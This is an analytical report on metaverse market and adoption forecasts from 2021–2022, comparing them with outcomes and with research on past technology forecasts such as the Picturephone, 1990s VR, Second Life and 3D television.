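The banks' figures hid this disagreement. The analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs at least showed their working. Ng, Steiger and colleagues (2021), in *Framing the Future of Web 3.0*, published six weeks after Facebook changed its name, estimated a "market opportunity" in three steps:

1. They took a United Nations figure for the digital economy, 15.5% of the world's output in 2018, and assumed that it had grown to 16.8% by 2021. That is about $15 trillion.
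2. They assumed that some share of this, *s*, would move into the metaverse.
3. They assumed that the metaverse would also create new business, equal to a further share of the digital economy, *e*.

The total is therefore $15 trillion × (*s* + *e*).

| Case | Share that moves (*s*) | New business (*e*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | 15% | 2.5% | $2.6 trillion |
| High case, with the assumptions in the text | 33% | 25% | $8.7 trillion |
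| High case, with the assumptions in their table | 33% | 50% | $12.5 trillion |
| For comparison: 1% moves and nothing new appears | 1% | 0% | $0.15 trillion |

The text gives $12.5 trillion as the high case, but the assumptions it describes produce only $8.7 trillion. Reaching $12.5 trillion requires new business worth half of today's digital economy, twice what the text states.

The method is a bigger problem than the error. The formula uses no measurements of virtual worlds, such as users, headsets or hours of use. The $15 trillion is the size of the existing digital economy, most of which has nothing to do with 3D. The analysts chose the percentages themselves, and even in their most pessimistic case, more than a seventh of that economy moves into the metaverse. They called the exercise "illustrative" and admitted that the range was broad.

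The figure was stated with more certainty as it spread. A month later, Eric Sheridan, one of the analysts, gave "a headline number" of as much as $8 trillion on the bank's podcast, in Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Metaverse and Web 3.0* (2022). He called this the midpoint of a range from $2 trillion to $12 trillion, though the midpoint is $7 trillion. He also put the digital economy at 20% to 25% of the world economy, which would raise every result by between 19% and 49%. The bank's investment arm, Goldman Sachs Asset Management, then told investors that the metaverse could become an $8 trillion market over the next two decades, without stating the assumptions behind the figure.

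Other forecasters also started from business that already existed. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that the metaverse could generate up to $5 trillion by 2030, including $2 trillion to $2.6 trillion from online shopping. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, forecast a market of about $800 billion by 2024, up from about $500 billion in 2020. The 2020 figure combined games, gaming hardware, live entertainment and social media, so the forecast required growth of only about 12% a year in businesses that were already growing.

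The bank Citi gave the highest estimate. *Citi says metaverse economy could be worth $13 trillion by 2030* (Morris, 2022) reports a range of $8 trillion to $13 trillion, with as many as 5 billion users. PYMNTS's *Citi’s Magical MetaFi Tour Predicts a $13T Metaverse Financial System* says the 5 billion included everyone who would enter through a phone, console or laptop, and that only about 1 billion would have a truly immersive experience. About a third of the world's people are offline, so 5 billion is close to the total number of internet users. Ronit Ghose, who co-wrote the Citi report, told Ledger Insights that the trillions were a "target addressable market", meaning the most a product could sell if it won every customer it might serve, rather than a forecast of sales.

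The estimates also contradict each other. Blockworks' *Morgan Stanley Sees $8 Trillion Metaverse Market* reports that the bank expected $8 trillion from China alone, as much as Goldman Sachs expected from the whole world. Zuckerberg, who had staked his company on the idea, had hoped for only hundreds of billions of dollars of commerce within a decade. Citi's lowest estimate is more than eight times the upper limit of "hundreds of billions."

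### Forecasts that are now due

Few of the trillion-dollar forecasts can be checked before 2030. Two forecasts about people have already reached their deadlines.

On February 7, 2022, the research firm Gartner (2022) predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse "for work, shopping, education, social and/or entertainment." It defined the metaverse broadly, as a lasting, shared virtual space that offered "enhanced immersive experiences" and that people could enter from any device, including a tablet. Gartner had also forecast mass use of virtual worlds in 2007.

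No one seems to have directly measured whether a quarter of people spend an hour a day in the metaverse, as Gartner predicted, but an upper limit is enough to judge the prediction. A quarter of the world's population is about 2 billion people. In 2024 Sweeney counted about 800 million people a month in Fortnite, Roblox and similar worlds. Even if all of them had played for an hour every day, they would have been only 40% of Gartner's total. Many play far less often, and Roblox, one of the largest of these worlds, has averaged about 150 million people a day at its peak. If Gartner meant a quarter of internet users, the target falls to about 1.4 billion, which is still far more than 800 million.

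The forecast was therefore wrong by a wide margin. Counting ordinary social media and video as the metaverse would make it correct, but then it had already come true when Gartner published it. Gartner also predicted that 30% of organizations would have products and services "ready for metaverse" by 2026, but it did not explain what "ready" meant, so nobody can check that prediction.

The other forecast came from Richard Kerris, an executive at the graphics chip maker Nvidia. In a Bloomberg article carried by the South African news site TechCentral on November 1, 2021, he promised that "all of us" would be in the metaverse within five years, "in one way or another." The five years ended a month ago. Taken literally, the promise failed, because billions of people have no internet connection. It also failed if "all of us" meant people in rich countries, most of whom don't spend time in shared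 3D worlds.

Kerris could still defend the promise by relying on "in one way or another." He described a virtual copy of a BMW factory, in which the carmaker could plan a new model before changing the real production line. Someone who drives a car from that factory has arguably had some contact with the metaverse. If that is enough, the promise was almost certain to come true and had nothing to do with how people would spend their time.

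Narrower forecasts from the same period were much more accurate. In the same article, Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought Meta would need at least three years to reach a base of 15 million to 20 million headsets. It had sold nearly 20 million by early 2023, though many were no longer in use. Ng and colleagues expected Roblox to grow from about 47 million daily users to about 78 million by 2024, and its average that year was about 83 million. Both forecasts looked about three years ahead, at products people already used and in units that someone was counting. Goldman's analysts could therefore forecast adoption quite accurately, but they arrived at their $12.5 trillion figure through a different kind of exercise.

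### How forecasts persuade

A forecast can help to bring about what it predicts. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente described how statements about a future technology attract investors, guide what engineers work on and help managers to justify projects. Van Lente had earlier shown how a promise can turn into a requirement. Once enough people accept that a technology is coming, a company has to explain why it is not preparing for it.

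Csernyik (2022), in *Future Returns*, cites a count showing that mentions of "metaverse" in investor presentations rose from seven in 2020 to at least 128 in 2021. Gartner predicted in a press release that 25% of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse, without explaining there how it arrived at that figure. It warned companies against investing heavily in any one metaverse but advised product managers to "learn, explore and prepare." A month later, the World Economic Forum's *We could be spending an hour a day in the metaverse* (2022) repeated the prediction as the finding of "a new study."

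*Value creation in the metaverse* (2022), a set of slides McKinsey presented to the International Monetary Fund, estimates that the metaverse may reach $5 trillion by 2030. The slides also put investment in the metaverse at about $120 billion in 2022, roughly twice the 2021 total. More than half of that was Microsoft's planned $69 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard, which makes conventional video games. A quarter of the executives in McKinsey's survey expected the metaverse to bring in more than 15% of corporate revenue within five years. They had presumably read forecasts like McKinsey's, so their answers may not be independent evidence.

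The reasoning could then become circular. Forecasts encouraged companies to invest, and people cited the investment as evidence for the forecasts. Deloitte's Kulasooriya and colleagues used Meta's spending this way, as did Baig in the canvass, and Pew mentioned the money in its introduction to the question. Neither the 54% nor the executives' optimism is therefore independent of the market forecasts. A reader of all these sources might think several groups had reached the same conclusion separately, when many were responding to the same few announcements.

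### Who gained from the forecasts

In his 2023 article *Into the Metaverse*, the Canadian sociologist Vincent Mosco argued that the large platform and gaming companies planned to use the metaverse to expand their market share. He placed the metaverse in a long series of utopian visions of digital technology.

The interests behind these claims are easy to identify. Zuckerberg wanted a platform that Apple did not control, and Nvidia and Epic sell chips and software for 3D worlds. Gartner's press release ended by advertising a webinar and research for its clients. Goldman Sachs disclosed that it had earned investment banking fees in the previous 12 months from Meta, Roblox and Snap, all of which its analysts discussed. American rules require such disclosures, and the analysts certified that the views were their own, so the fees are a reason for caution but do not prove bias.

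In *The always-future revolution* (2023), the technology critic Paris Marx described the metaverse as a repeat of a cycle in which the industry picks a technology, the press promotes it, investors rush in and the market collapses. Marx thought the pandemic explained the timing, because technology companies had seen during lockdowns how much they earned when people spent more time on screens. "But who is really asking for a transition from the physical to digital world," Marx wrote.

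That is the right question, but the argument about cycles proves less than Marx thought. The same essay also placed ChatGPT in the cycle, and more than a billion people now use AI. In 2021, Nvidia had at least as much interest in promoting AI as in promoting the metaverse. Interests and hype were behind both, so they don't help a reader decide which prediction to believe. Early use was a better guide. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while most visitors to Horizon Worlds did not return after the first month.

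Mosco was more careful about the future. He thought Meta's mistakes mattered less than the continuing appeal of virtual worlds, and that the problems of 2022 did not limit what companies might build later.

### Why coordination was not enough

A reasonable defense of these forecasts is that they can help buyers and developers coordinate. A headset is worth more to people whose friends own one. Developers want to write for devices with many users, and users want devices with many apps. If everyone waits for the others, nothing happens, even when everyone would be better off acting together. A shared forecast can give them all a reason to act at once.

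For decades, chipmakers, their equipment suppliers and software companies successfully planned around Moore's law, and their shared schedule helped keep the law true. The schedule was useful whether or not anyone thought progress was inevitable.

In the Pew canvass, Mark Nottingham, an engineer who had long worked on internet standards, complained that there were no efforts to set common standards and that the likely result was "3D Facebook, more or less." Such an effort began within months. ThinkAdvisor's *The Metaverse Is Coming, and It Could Be Worth Trillions* (2022) reports that in June 2022 Microsoft, Qualcomm, Adobe, Ikea, Alibaba and others joined with standards organizations to announce the Metaverse Standards Forum, which would coordinate the development of open protocols.

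The comparison with chips fails mainly because the metaverse forecasts depended on the cooperation of billions of consumers, most of whom never saw them. Moore's law was a forecast of what the industry itself would produce, and the companies that relied on it could make it come true by spending money and hiring engineers. A bank can persuade an investor that others will invest, but it has much less influence over whether a teenager's friends buy headsets.

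The companies also used the word "metaverse" for different products. Meta was building headsets and a social app for them, Epic wanted people to meet in games on any screen, and Nvidia was selling software for virtual factories. Citi's *Metaverse and Money* (2022) described an open, community-owned version of the web. Money spent on one of these did little for the others, so the total investment overstates how much the companies were working toward the same goal.

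Even perfect coordination works only if people enjoy the virtual world once everyone has joined. A forecast can change how many other people someone expects to find there, but it can't make their company more enjoyable in a headset than on a phone. The Meta employees building Horizon Worlds provide a small test, since they could easily get headsets and had colleagues to meet there. Their manager complained in 2022 that they hardly used it. A shortage of other users is a poor explanation for their low use, though they may simply have disliked an unfinished product.

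Lack of money also doesn't explain why Meta's version of the metaverse didn't attract enough users. Enthusiasm faded quickly, and in January 2023 McKinsey told chief executives that the metaverse was too big to ignore but that "its future is far from certain." Meta kept spending for years anyway. The expectations did attract capital, as Borup and colleagues would predict.

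## How earlier forecasts of this kind turned out

Long before 2021, forecasters predicted that better components would lead to mass adoption, and enough time has passed to check many of their predictions. Researchers have scored thousands of technology forecasts, but most were about costs or whether a device would exist. Evidence on adoption comes largely from individual cases, which a writer can select to support almost any conclusion.

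### Forecasting costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well a technology's past costs predict its future costs. They gathered yearly data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most were chemicals, but the list also included transistors, solar panels, television sets and Japanese beer.

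Their model is a random walk with drift in the logarithm of cost. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

In the model, a lucky or unlucky year shifts the cost permanently, because nothing pulls it back to an earlier trend line. Farmer and Lafond forecast costs by averaging the yearly changes over the previous *m* years and assuming that this average would continue for another *t* years.

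Such a forecast can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, which adds *t* to the variance of the error, measured in units of the variance of one year's shock. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from only *m* noisy changes. That estimate has a variance of 1/*m*, and projecting it *t* years ahead multiplies the variance by *t*². Together they give:

error variance = *t* + *t*²/*m*

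The table applies the rule to ten years of data (*m* = 10). For solar panels, whose price fell about 10% a year with shocks of about 15%, it also shows the expected fall in price and the typical error (one standard deviation).

| Years ahead | Error variance | Expected fall in solar price | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 10 | 20 | 2.7-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 20 | 60 | 7.4-fold | 3.2-fold |

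From the first row to the last, the horizon grows fourfold but the variance grows eightfold. Farmer and Lafond also multiply each variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), because the forecaster has to estimate the size of the shocks too. With ten years of data, this raises each variance by 29%.

To test the rule, they made forecasts from each past year using the previous five yearly changes, then compared them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the rule predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, which they attributed to good and bad years coming in runs. At the longest horizons, where they had the least data, progress also tended to be slower than forecast.

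For chips, this supports step 3 of the trajectory argument, that the technology keeps improving. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year, with yearly shocks of about 24%. Extrapolating from ten years of data would give a 148-fold fall over the next ten. Even with the squared error doubled, a typical result lies between about 32-fold and 680-fold. A large improvement is therefore a safe prediction, though its exact size is very uncertain.

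The study is weaker evidence about technology in general. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1950s could not have known that nuclear power would be among the 13 dropped and solar panels among the 53 kept. The data also include no headset lenses or wide-angle displays, the parts that improved most slowly.

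Even a perfect cost forecast would be little help in predicting adoption. Black-and-white televisions became about 7% cheaper each year, but nobody could have used that trend to tell when families would replace them with color sets.

A second trend line does not necessarily add independent evidence. Wright's law relates a technology's cost to the total number of units produced, rather than to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time and reports that their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

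### Whether the technology arrived

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked whether old predictions had come true. Of the nine forecast features they examined, only method and time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and shorter horizons did better than longer ones. Experts were good at predicting whether an event would happen, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

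*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14% of longer ones. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. Under this fairly generous rule, Zuckerberg's hope of a billion people within a decade, had it been a forecast, would count as a success if the billionth person joined at any time from 2028 to 2034.

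These rates apply only to forecasts clear enough to check. New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger study from 2012, in which analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055. Sweeney's claim that the metaverse was "to some extent, inevitable" would probably have been too vague to include in such a sample, and forecasts that are left out cannot lower the measured accuracy.

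*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to 423 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, many of them about the economy, population or energy. In its examples, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. A success rate that mixes the two kinds of forecast gives little idea of how often predictions of mass use come true.

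Kott and Perconti obtained a much higher figure by leaving out adoption. They collected 81 predictions, published between 1991 and 2000, about military technology in 2020. Some came from a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A prediction counted as fully correct if by 2020 any developed country had tested or sold a finished system, or used one, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, computing and communications scored 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65.

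The gap between 0.76 and 14% comes largely from how forecasts were scored in the two studies. Kott and Perconti gave partial credit and didn't penalize a forecast if the technology arrived early, while Fye and colleagues required the technology to arrive near a particular date. Kott and Perconti recommended judging forecasts by technical readiness because adoption also depends on markets and competition. This makes sense for an army planning its research, but by that standard the forecast of a metaverse came true in December 2021, when Meta opened Horizon Worlds to the public. The relevant forecast for this report is how many people would stay.

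An older review also found that forecasts about information technology did better than others. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely. For the forecasts about computers and communications, Kott and Perconti give a figure of about 80%.

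Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was skeptical that anyone could learn much from such reviews. He had commissioned Mullins's study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He noted that old forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and that reviewers seldom had a simple method to compare them with. Without one, a forecaster can score well by making only easy predictions. Mullins reported that all the forecasting methods did better than uninformed guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by her model of an uninformed guess or by the one Fye and colleagues used.

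### Forecasting how many people will use it

The most encouraging evidence on adoption comes from TechCast, a project that forecast the year in which a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries. Kott and Perconti report that its ten-year forecasts were off by an average of three years in one direction and one year in the other. But experts apparently judged whether a technology had reached 30%, so the result depends on how careful they were.

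*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, compiles 120 adoption histories. Adoption typically follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Wagenvoort found the patterns regular enough across technologies to produce forecasts whose stated probabilities matched the outcomes well. The forecast range can still be very wide, even for a technology that is already succeeding. His 90% interval for the world's solar electricity in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year.

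He included only technologies with complete S-curves, which leaves out products that stalled early. The method can therefore estimate how far a spreading technology will spread, but not how likely a new product is to start spreading. Skeptics should also be cautious about low early forecasts, because he found that standard methods of fitting the curve tend to underestimate the final level, sometimes even after 30% of the curve is visible.

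Headsets in 2021 had some sales history, but the metaverse had almost none. In *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) describe forecasting without such a history as an unsolved problem. They tried to make progress by asking 678 American adults in 2022 which of 65 consumer products they owned and how people in general would rate each one for usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and social approval. They then predicted each product's ownership with a model fitted to the other 64.

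Predictions based only on how many years a product had been on the market missed by 14.4 percentage points on average. Adding people's ratings cut the error to 12.0 points. Ratings from the language model Claude Opus 4.7 cut it to 7.1, but the model had been trained on text written after it was clear which products had caught on. The researchers checked whether this had influenced its ratings but could not rule it out.

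Ease of use received the most weight regardless of who did the rating. This is a bad sign for headsets, though only tentatively, because ease of use and social approval tended to go together. Adding the ratings to a product's age and 2022 ownership level did not improve predictions of how ownership would change between 2022 and 2025. The average error was about 2.6 points either way. All 65 products had been on sale for years, so the study did not test forecasts made before a product's launch.

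### The Picturephone

AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, made a very similar forecast half a century before Zuckerberg. In *The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 magazine issue from AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, executive vice president Julius Molnar predicted that the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication before 2000. He reasoned that the telegraph had overcome distance for written words and the telephone for spoken ones, so the Picturephone would do the same for faces.

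Molnar also had evidence from working equipment and early users. The Picturephone ran over ordinary telephone wires, using two extra pairs for the picture and amplifiers about every mile. It showed about 250 lines on a screen roughly five inches square. Molnar reported that Bell Labs and AT&T staff who used it regularly felt closer to the person they were talking to. Westinghouse Electric was testing 41 sets, and Bell Labs described the users there as enthusiastic. People seeing the Picturephone for the first time worried about how they would look, but Molnar expected this to wear off.

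According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, AT&T officials expected the Picturephone to have 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and 3 million by the mid-1980s. Digital Trends gives a lower forecast for 1975, of 50,000 sets in 25 cities. The service launched in Pittsburgh in 1970, and a year later the city had 33 sets. In 1973, AT&T gave up trying to sell the service nationwide.

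NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* puts the cost at $500 million and quotes A. Michael Noll, who had worked for AT&T, as saying that the failure "had little to do with either technology or cost." Noll thought a telephone call already met most people's needs. He used to ask lecture audiences who would like to see the person they were calling, and some raised their hands, but almost nobody did when he asked who would like to be seen. He also thought large companies stopped doing objective market research once senior managers had committed to a product.

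Noll's polls were informal, and he may have dismissed other causes too quickly. The first Picturephones had no long-distance service, and both people on a call needed a set. With 33 sets in Pittsburgh, a subscriber could reach at most 32 others by video, so some people who would have liked video calls had nobody to call.

Billions of people can now make video calls. *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020) mentions how easily people can use FaceTime, Skype and Zoom. Molnar was therefore right about the technology, but decades off on the date. He was also wrong that video calls would displace other means of communication, since people still make voice calls and send a great many text messages. Video calls spread after phones and laptops came with built-in cameras, so people didn't have to buy a separate device.

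Skeptics of video calls were wrong too. When internet video calls were already available, Invention & Technology called them a niche product and said of simulated eye contact that "no matter how close you come, it's never close enough." Expecting video calls to arrive late would have been a better forecast than taking the Picturephone as proof that people would never want them.

### Virtual reality in the 1990s

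The first wave of enthusiasm for VR came in the early 1990s. The 1992 science fiction film *The Lawnmower Man* opened with a prediction that VR would be in widespread use by the turn of the millennium, and companies were investing on a similar assumption. Virtuality put VR machines in arcades. Sega announced a home headset in 1993 and later canceled it. In 1995 Nintendo released the Virtual Boy, a stand-mounted 3D display in red and black that did not track the player's head. It sold fewer than a million units, and Nintendo dropped it within about a year.

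Forecasters at the time correctly expected computers to become much faster and cheaper. The Oculus Rift of 2016 cost $599 and required a PC, while laboratory systems of the early 1990s had cost tens of thousands of dollars and drawn far cruder pictures. Yet in 2021 manufacturers shipped only about 11 million headsets, compared with more than a billion smartphones.

Enthusiasts in the 1990s said that VR would become popular once the hardware was good enough, but they didn't say how good it had to be. Processors had improved roughly a thousandfold by 2016, yet people could still make the same prediction then and again in 2021. Without a stated threshold, no amount of progress in components can show that the prediction was wrong.

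### Gartner's 2007 forecast

In April 2007 Gartner predicted that 80% of active internet users would have a "second life" in a virtual world by the end of 2011. The phrase came from Second Life, an online world where people built houses, traded and talked as avatars. Hunter Walk had worked at its maker, Linden Lab. In *Gartner Gets an Avatar* (2007), he wrote that the prediction might not be an exaggeration, given how fast similar sites were growing.

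Gartner's advice was more careful than the headline of iTnews' article, *Most web users to have 'second life' by 2011*. The article reports that Gartner told companies to limit their spending, treat virtual worlds as a long-term experiment and not expect profits from most of them within three years. Gartner also said that growth was lower than it appeared and that virtual worlds were not games.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher in online learning, rejected the forecast within weeks. In *80% with a Second Life* (2007), he wrote that there was an outside chance of reaching 80% if trying a virtual world once counted, but no chance if only active participation did. It was also unclear how many people Gartner meant. Writers Write's *Gartner Says 50 Million in Virtual Worlds by 2011* (2007) cites an article that put the number at 50 million to 60 million, but 80% of the about 2 billion people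 online by 2011 would have been around 1.6 billion.

Gartner's forecast failed by a wide margin. Even Sweeney's count of 800 million monthly players in 2024, thirteen years after the forecast's deadline, is only half of 1.6 billion. Those people were also playing games, and Gartner had said virtual worlds were not games. Gartner made a similar forecast in 2022, and it failed too.

The 2007 forecast was based on growth in registrations, which were free and often didn't lead to active use. bnconcepts (2008), a blog, reposted a market research forecast that put Second Life at 12 million registrants but only about one million active users. The forecast projected that virtual worlds would approach a billion registrants and that the active share would rise from under 10% to 27% by 2017, which implies about 270 million active users. That may have been roughly right, or only a few years early, if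 games such as Roblox and Minecraft count as virtual worlds, but it was far too high if they don't.

Elon University cited the 80% figure as background to an earlier expert survey on virtual worlds, along with a 2007 conference session at MIT on the "future of the metaverse." Researchers were already discussing the idea under that name fourteen years before Facebook changed its own.

### 3D television

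After the film *Avatar* became a hit in the winter of 2009–2010, television makers bet that viewers would want 3D at home. Sony had said in late 2009 that it expected 3D sets to make up 30% to 50% of the televisions it sold in the year to March 2013.

Television panels had become fast enough to show each eye its own picture in turn, while shutters in the viewer's glasses blocked the other eye, so 3D added little to the price of an expensive set. Manufacturers sold tens of millions of 3D televisions, but many buyers would have wanted the set without 3D, and rarely or never used it. The sports broadcaster ESPN opened a 3D channel in 2010 and closed it in 2013 because too few people were watching at home. LG and Sony, the last large manufacturers to offer 3D, stopped in 2017.

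3D television showed that people can buy a device without wanting its format. Sales figures alone would have made it look like a success, but most owners still preferred the flat picture, although the glasses and the shortage of programs put some of them off. A low number of headset users might reflect the price, the weight or a shortage of friends who own one. Those reasons explain less about 3D television, because its owners had already paid for the set, sat in their usual chairs and needed nobody else to join in.

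### Forecasts that came true

Many forecasts of the same kind succeeded. Reed Hastings has said that he and his co-founder chose the name Netflix in the 1990s because they expected to deliver films over the internet. They rented DVDs by post for about a decade and began streaming in 2007, when enough homes had fast connections. Their reasoning resembled Zuckerberg's, but millions of people already rented films, so they had to predict only a new means of delivery.

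*Invention & Technology* gives older examples. A 1958 article in *Popular Mechanics* predicted speakerphones, call forwarding and voice mail, and two years later *Changing Times* predicted fax machines, worldwide direct dialing and handheld portable phones. All of these arrived. The same two articles also predicted video calls, so writers reasoning from the same technology made several correct forecasts and one that looked wrong for forty years.

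The most successful forecast was about smartphones. When Steve Jobs introduced the iPhone in January 2007, he set a target of 10 million sales in 2008, about 1% of the mobile phone market, and Apple sold more than 13 million. Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, said that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share. Jobs's target was modest and only two years away, and people already bought mobile phones by the hundred million.

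Bolder forecasts about the mobile internet took longer to come true. In 2000, mobile operators paid more than €80 billion in the British and German auctions for the radio spectrum they needed to offer it. For years the investment brought them little return, and in 2005 a critic could have listed the mobile internet as a failure alongside the Picturephone. By 2015, most adults in rich countries carried a smartphone. Evans's comparison of VR with the early mobile phone draws on this history, which is the best precedent for the view that the metaverse is merely late.

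### How the choice of cases changes the answer

A reference class is the set of similar past cases a forecaster uses to judge how likely a new one is. Muehlhauser noticed that people who think long-range forecasting works usually list a few old predictions that look prescient, while people who think it doesn't list a few famous mistakes. The same habit affects arguments about the metaverse. Laplace's rule gave 3/4 for the sequence from text to photos to video, but that figure depends heavily on which cases are included.

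| Cases counted | Successes | Chance that the next one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Picturephone, 1990s VR, Gartner's virtual worlds, 3D television | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Those four, online video and smartphones | 2 of 6 | 38% |
| The same six, counting video calls as a late success | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Photos and video on the internet | 2 of 2 | 75% |

None of these percentages is a good estimate for the metaverse, because the cases differ too much and are not a random sample. Advocates remember the technologies that succeeded because people still use them, while critics pick expensive, embarrassing flops such as the Picturephone and pass over dull predictions that came true, such as voice mail. Many more failures left no record, because a company that quietly cancels a product seldom publishes its forecasts for it. Vartanova and colleagues list this missing data on unsuccessful products as a persistent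 weakness of forecasting by analogy.

Whether a forecast came true also depends on how broadly we choose to define it. The forecast for video calling failed if it was about AT&T's product in 1980, but succeeded if it was about people seeing each other on calls at any date. It would be similarly debatable whether a metaverse that reached a billion people in 2045, through games on phones, had fulfilled the forecasts.

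A fairer method is to take every forecast from one source published before anyone knew the results, as Albright did with Kahn and Wiener's list. This avoids choosing forecasts by outcome, but the list still reflects what its compilers found interesting. It also contains few forecasts of anything similar to a shared virtual world.

Comparing the features of the successes and failures may be more useful than counting them. The Picturephone, the headsets of the 1990s and 3D television all added realism, but users had to appear on camera, strap on a display or wear special glasses. Online video and smartphones mostly saved people effort. This pattern is consistent with the weight given to ease of use in the study by Vartanova and colleagues, but a pattern found after the results are known is likely to have exceptions. Color television, for example, succeeded by adding only realism. It required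 nothing new of viewers, though it still took until the early 1970s, almost 20 years after regular broadcasts began, to reach half of American homes. On this view, headsets would have to become nearly effortless to use before their realism could attract buyers.

### Using the metaverse to dismiss AI forecasts

Some commentators cite the metaverse as a reason to doubt forecasts about AI. In The Daily Wire's *The Metaverse Was Never Inevitable*, a 2026 opinion piece, Spencer Klavan objected that the people who went "all-in on the metaverse" were now saying that AI would change everything. He is right to distrust the salesmen, but the evidence in the two cases is very different, and Klavan himself granted that AI was far more useful and workable. The field of view of mainstream headsets has barely widened since 2016, and most visitors to Horizon Worlds soon left. AI systems have improved quickly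 at tasks that people already wanted done, such as writing software and solving mathematical problems, and more than a billion people use them. Forecasters of AI adoption can therefore work from a rising trend, which forecasters of the metaverse never had. Klavan also wrote that "present trends generally do not continue," but in Farmer and Lafond's data cost trends mostly did continue, with errors that grew over time. Zuckerberg's failed prediction is a reason to give less weight to his next one, whatever its subject, but it is very weak evidence about a technology whose abilities other people can measure. The comparison is a better reason to doubt predictions of how AI will change work or social life decades from now, because those also depend on what people choose to do with it.
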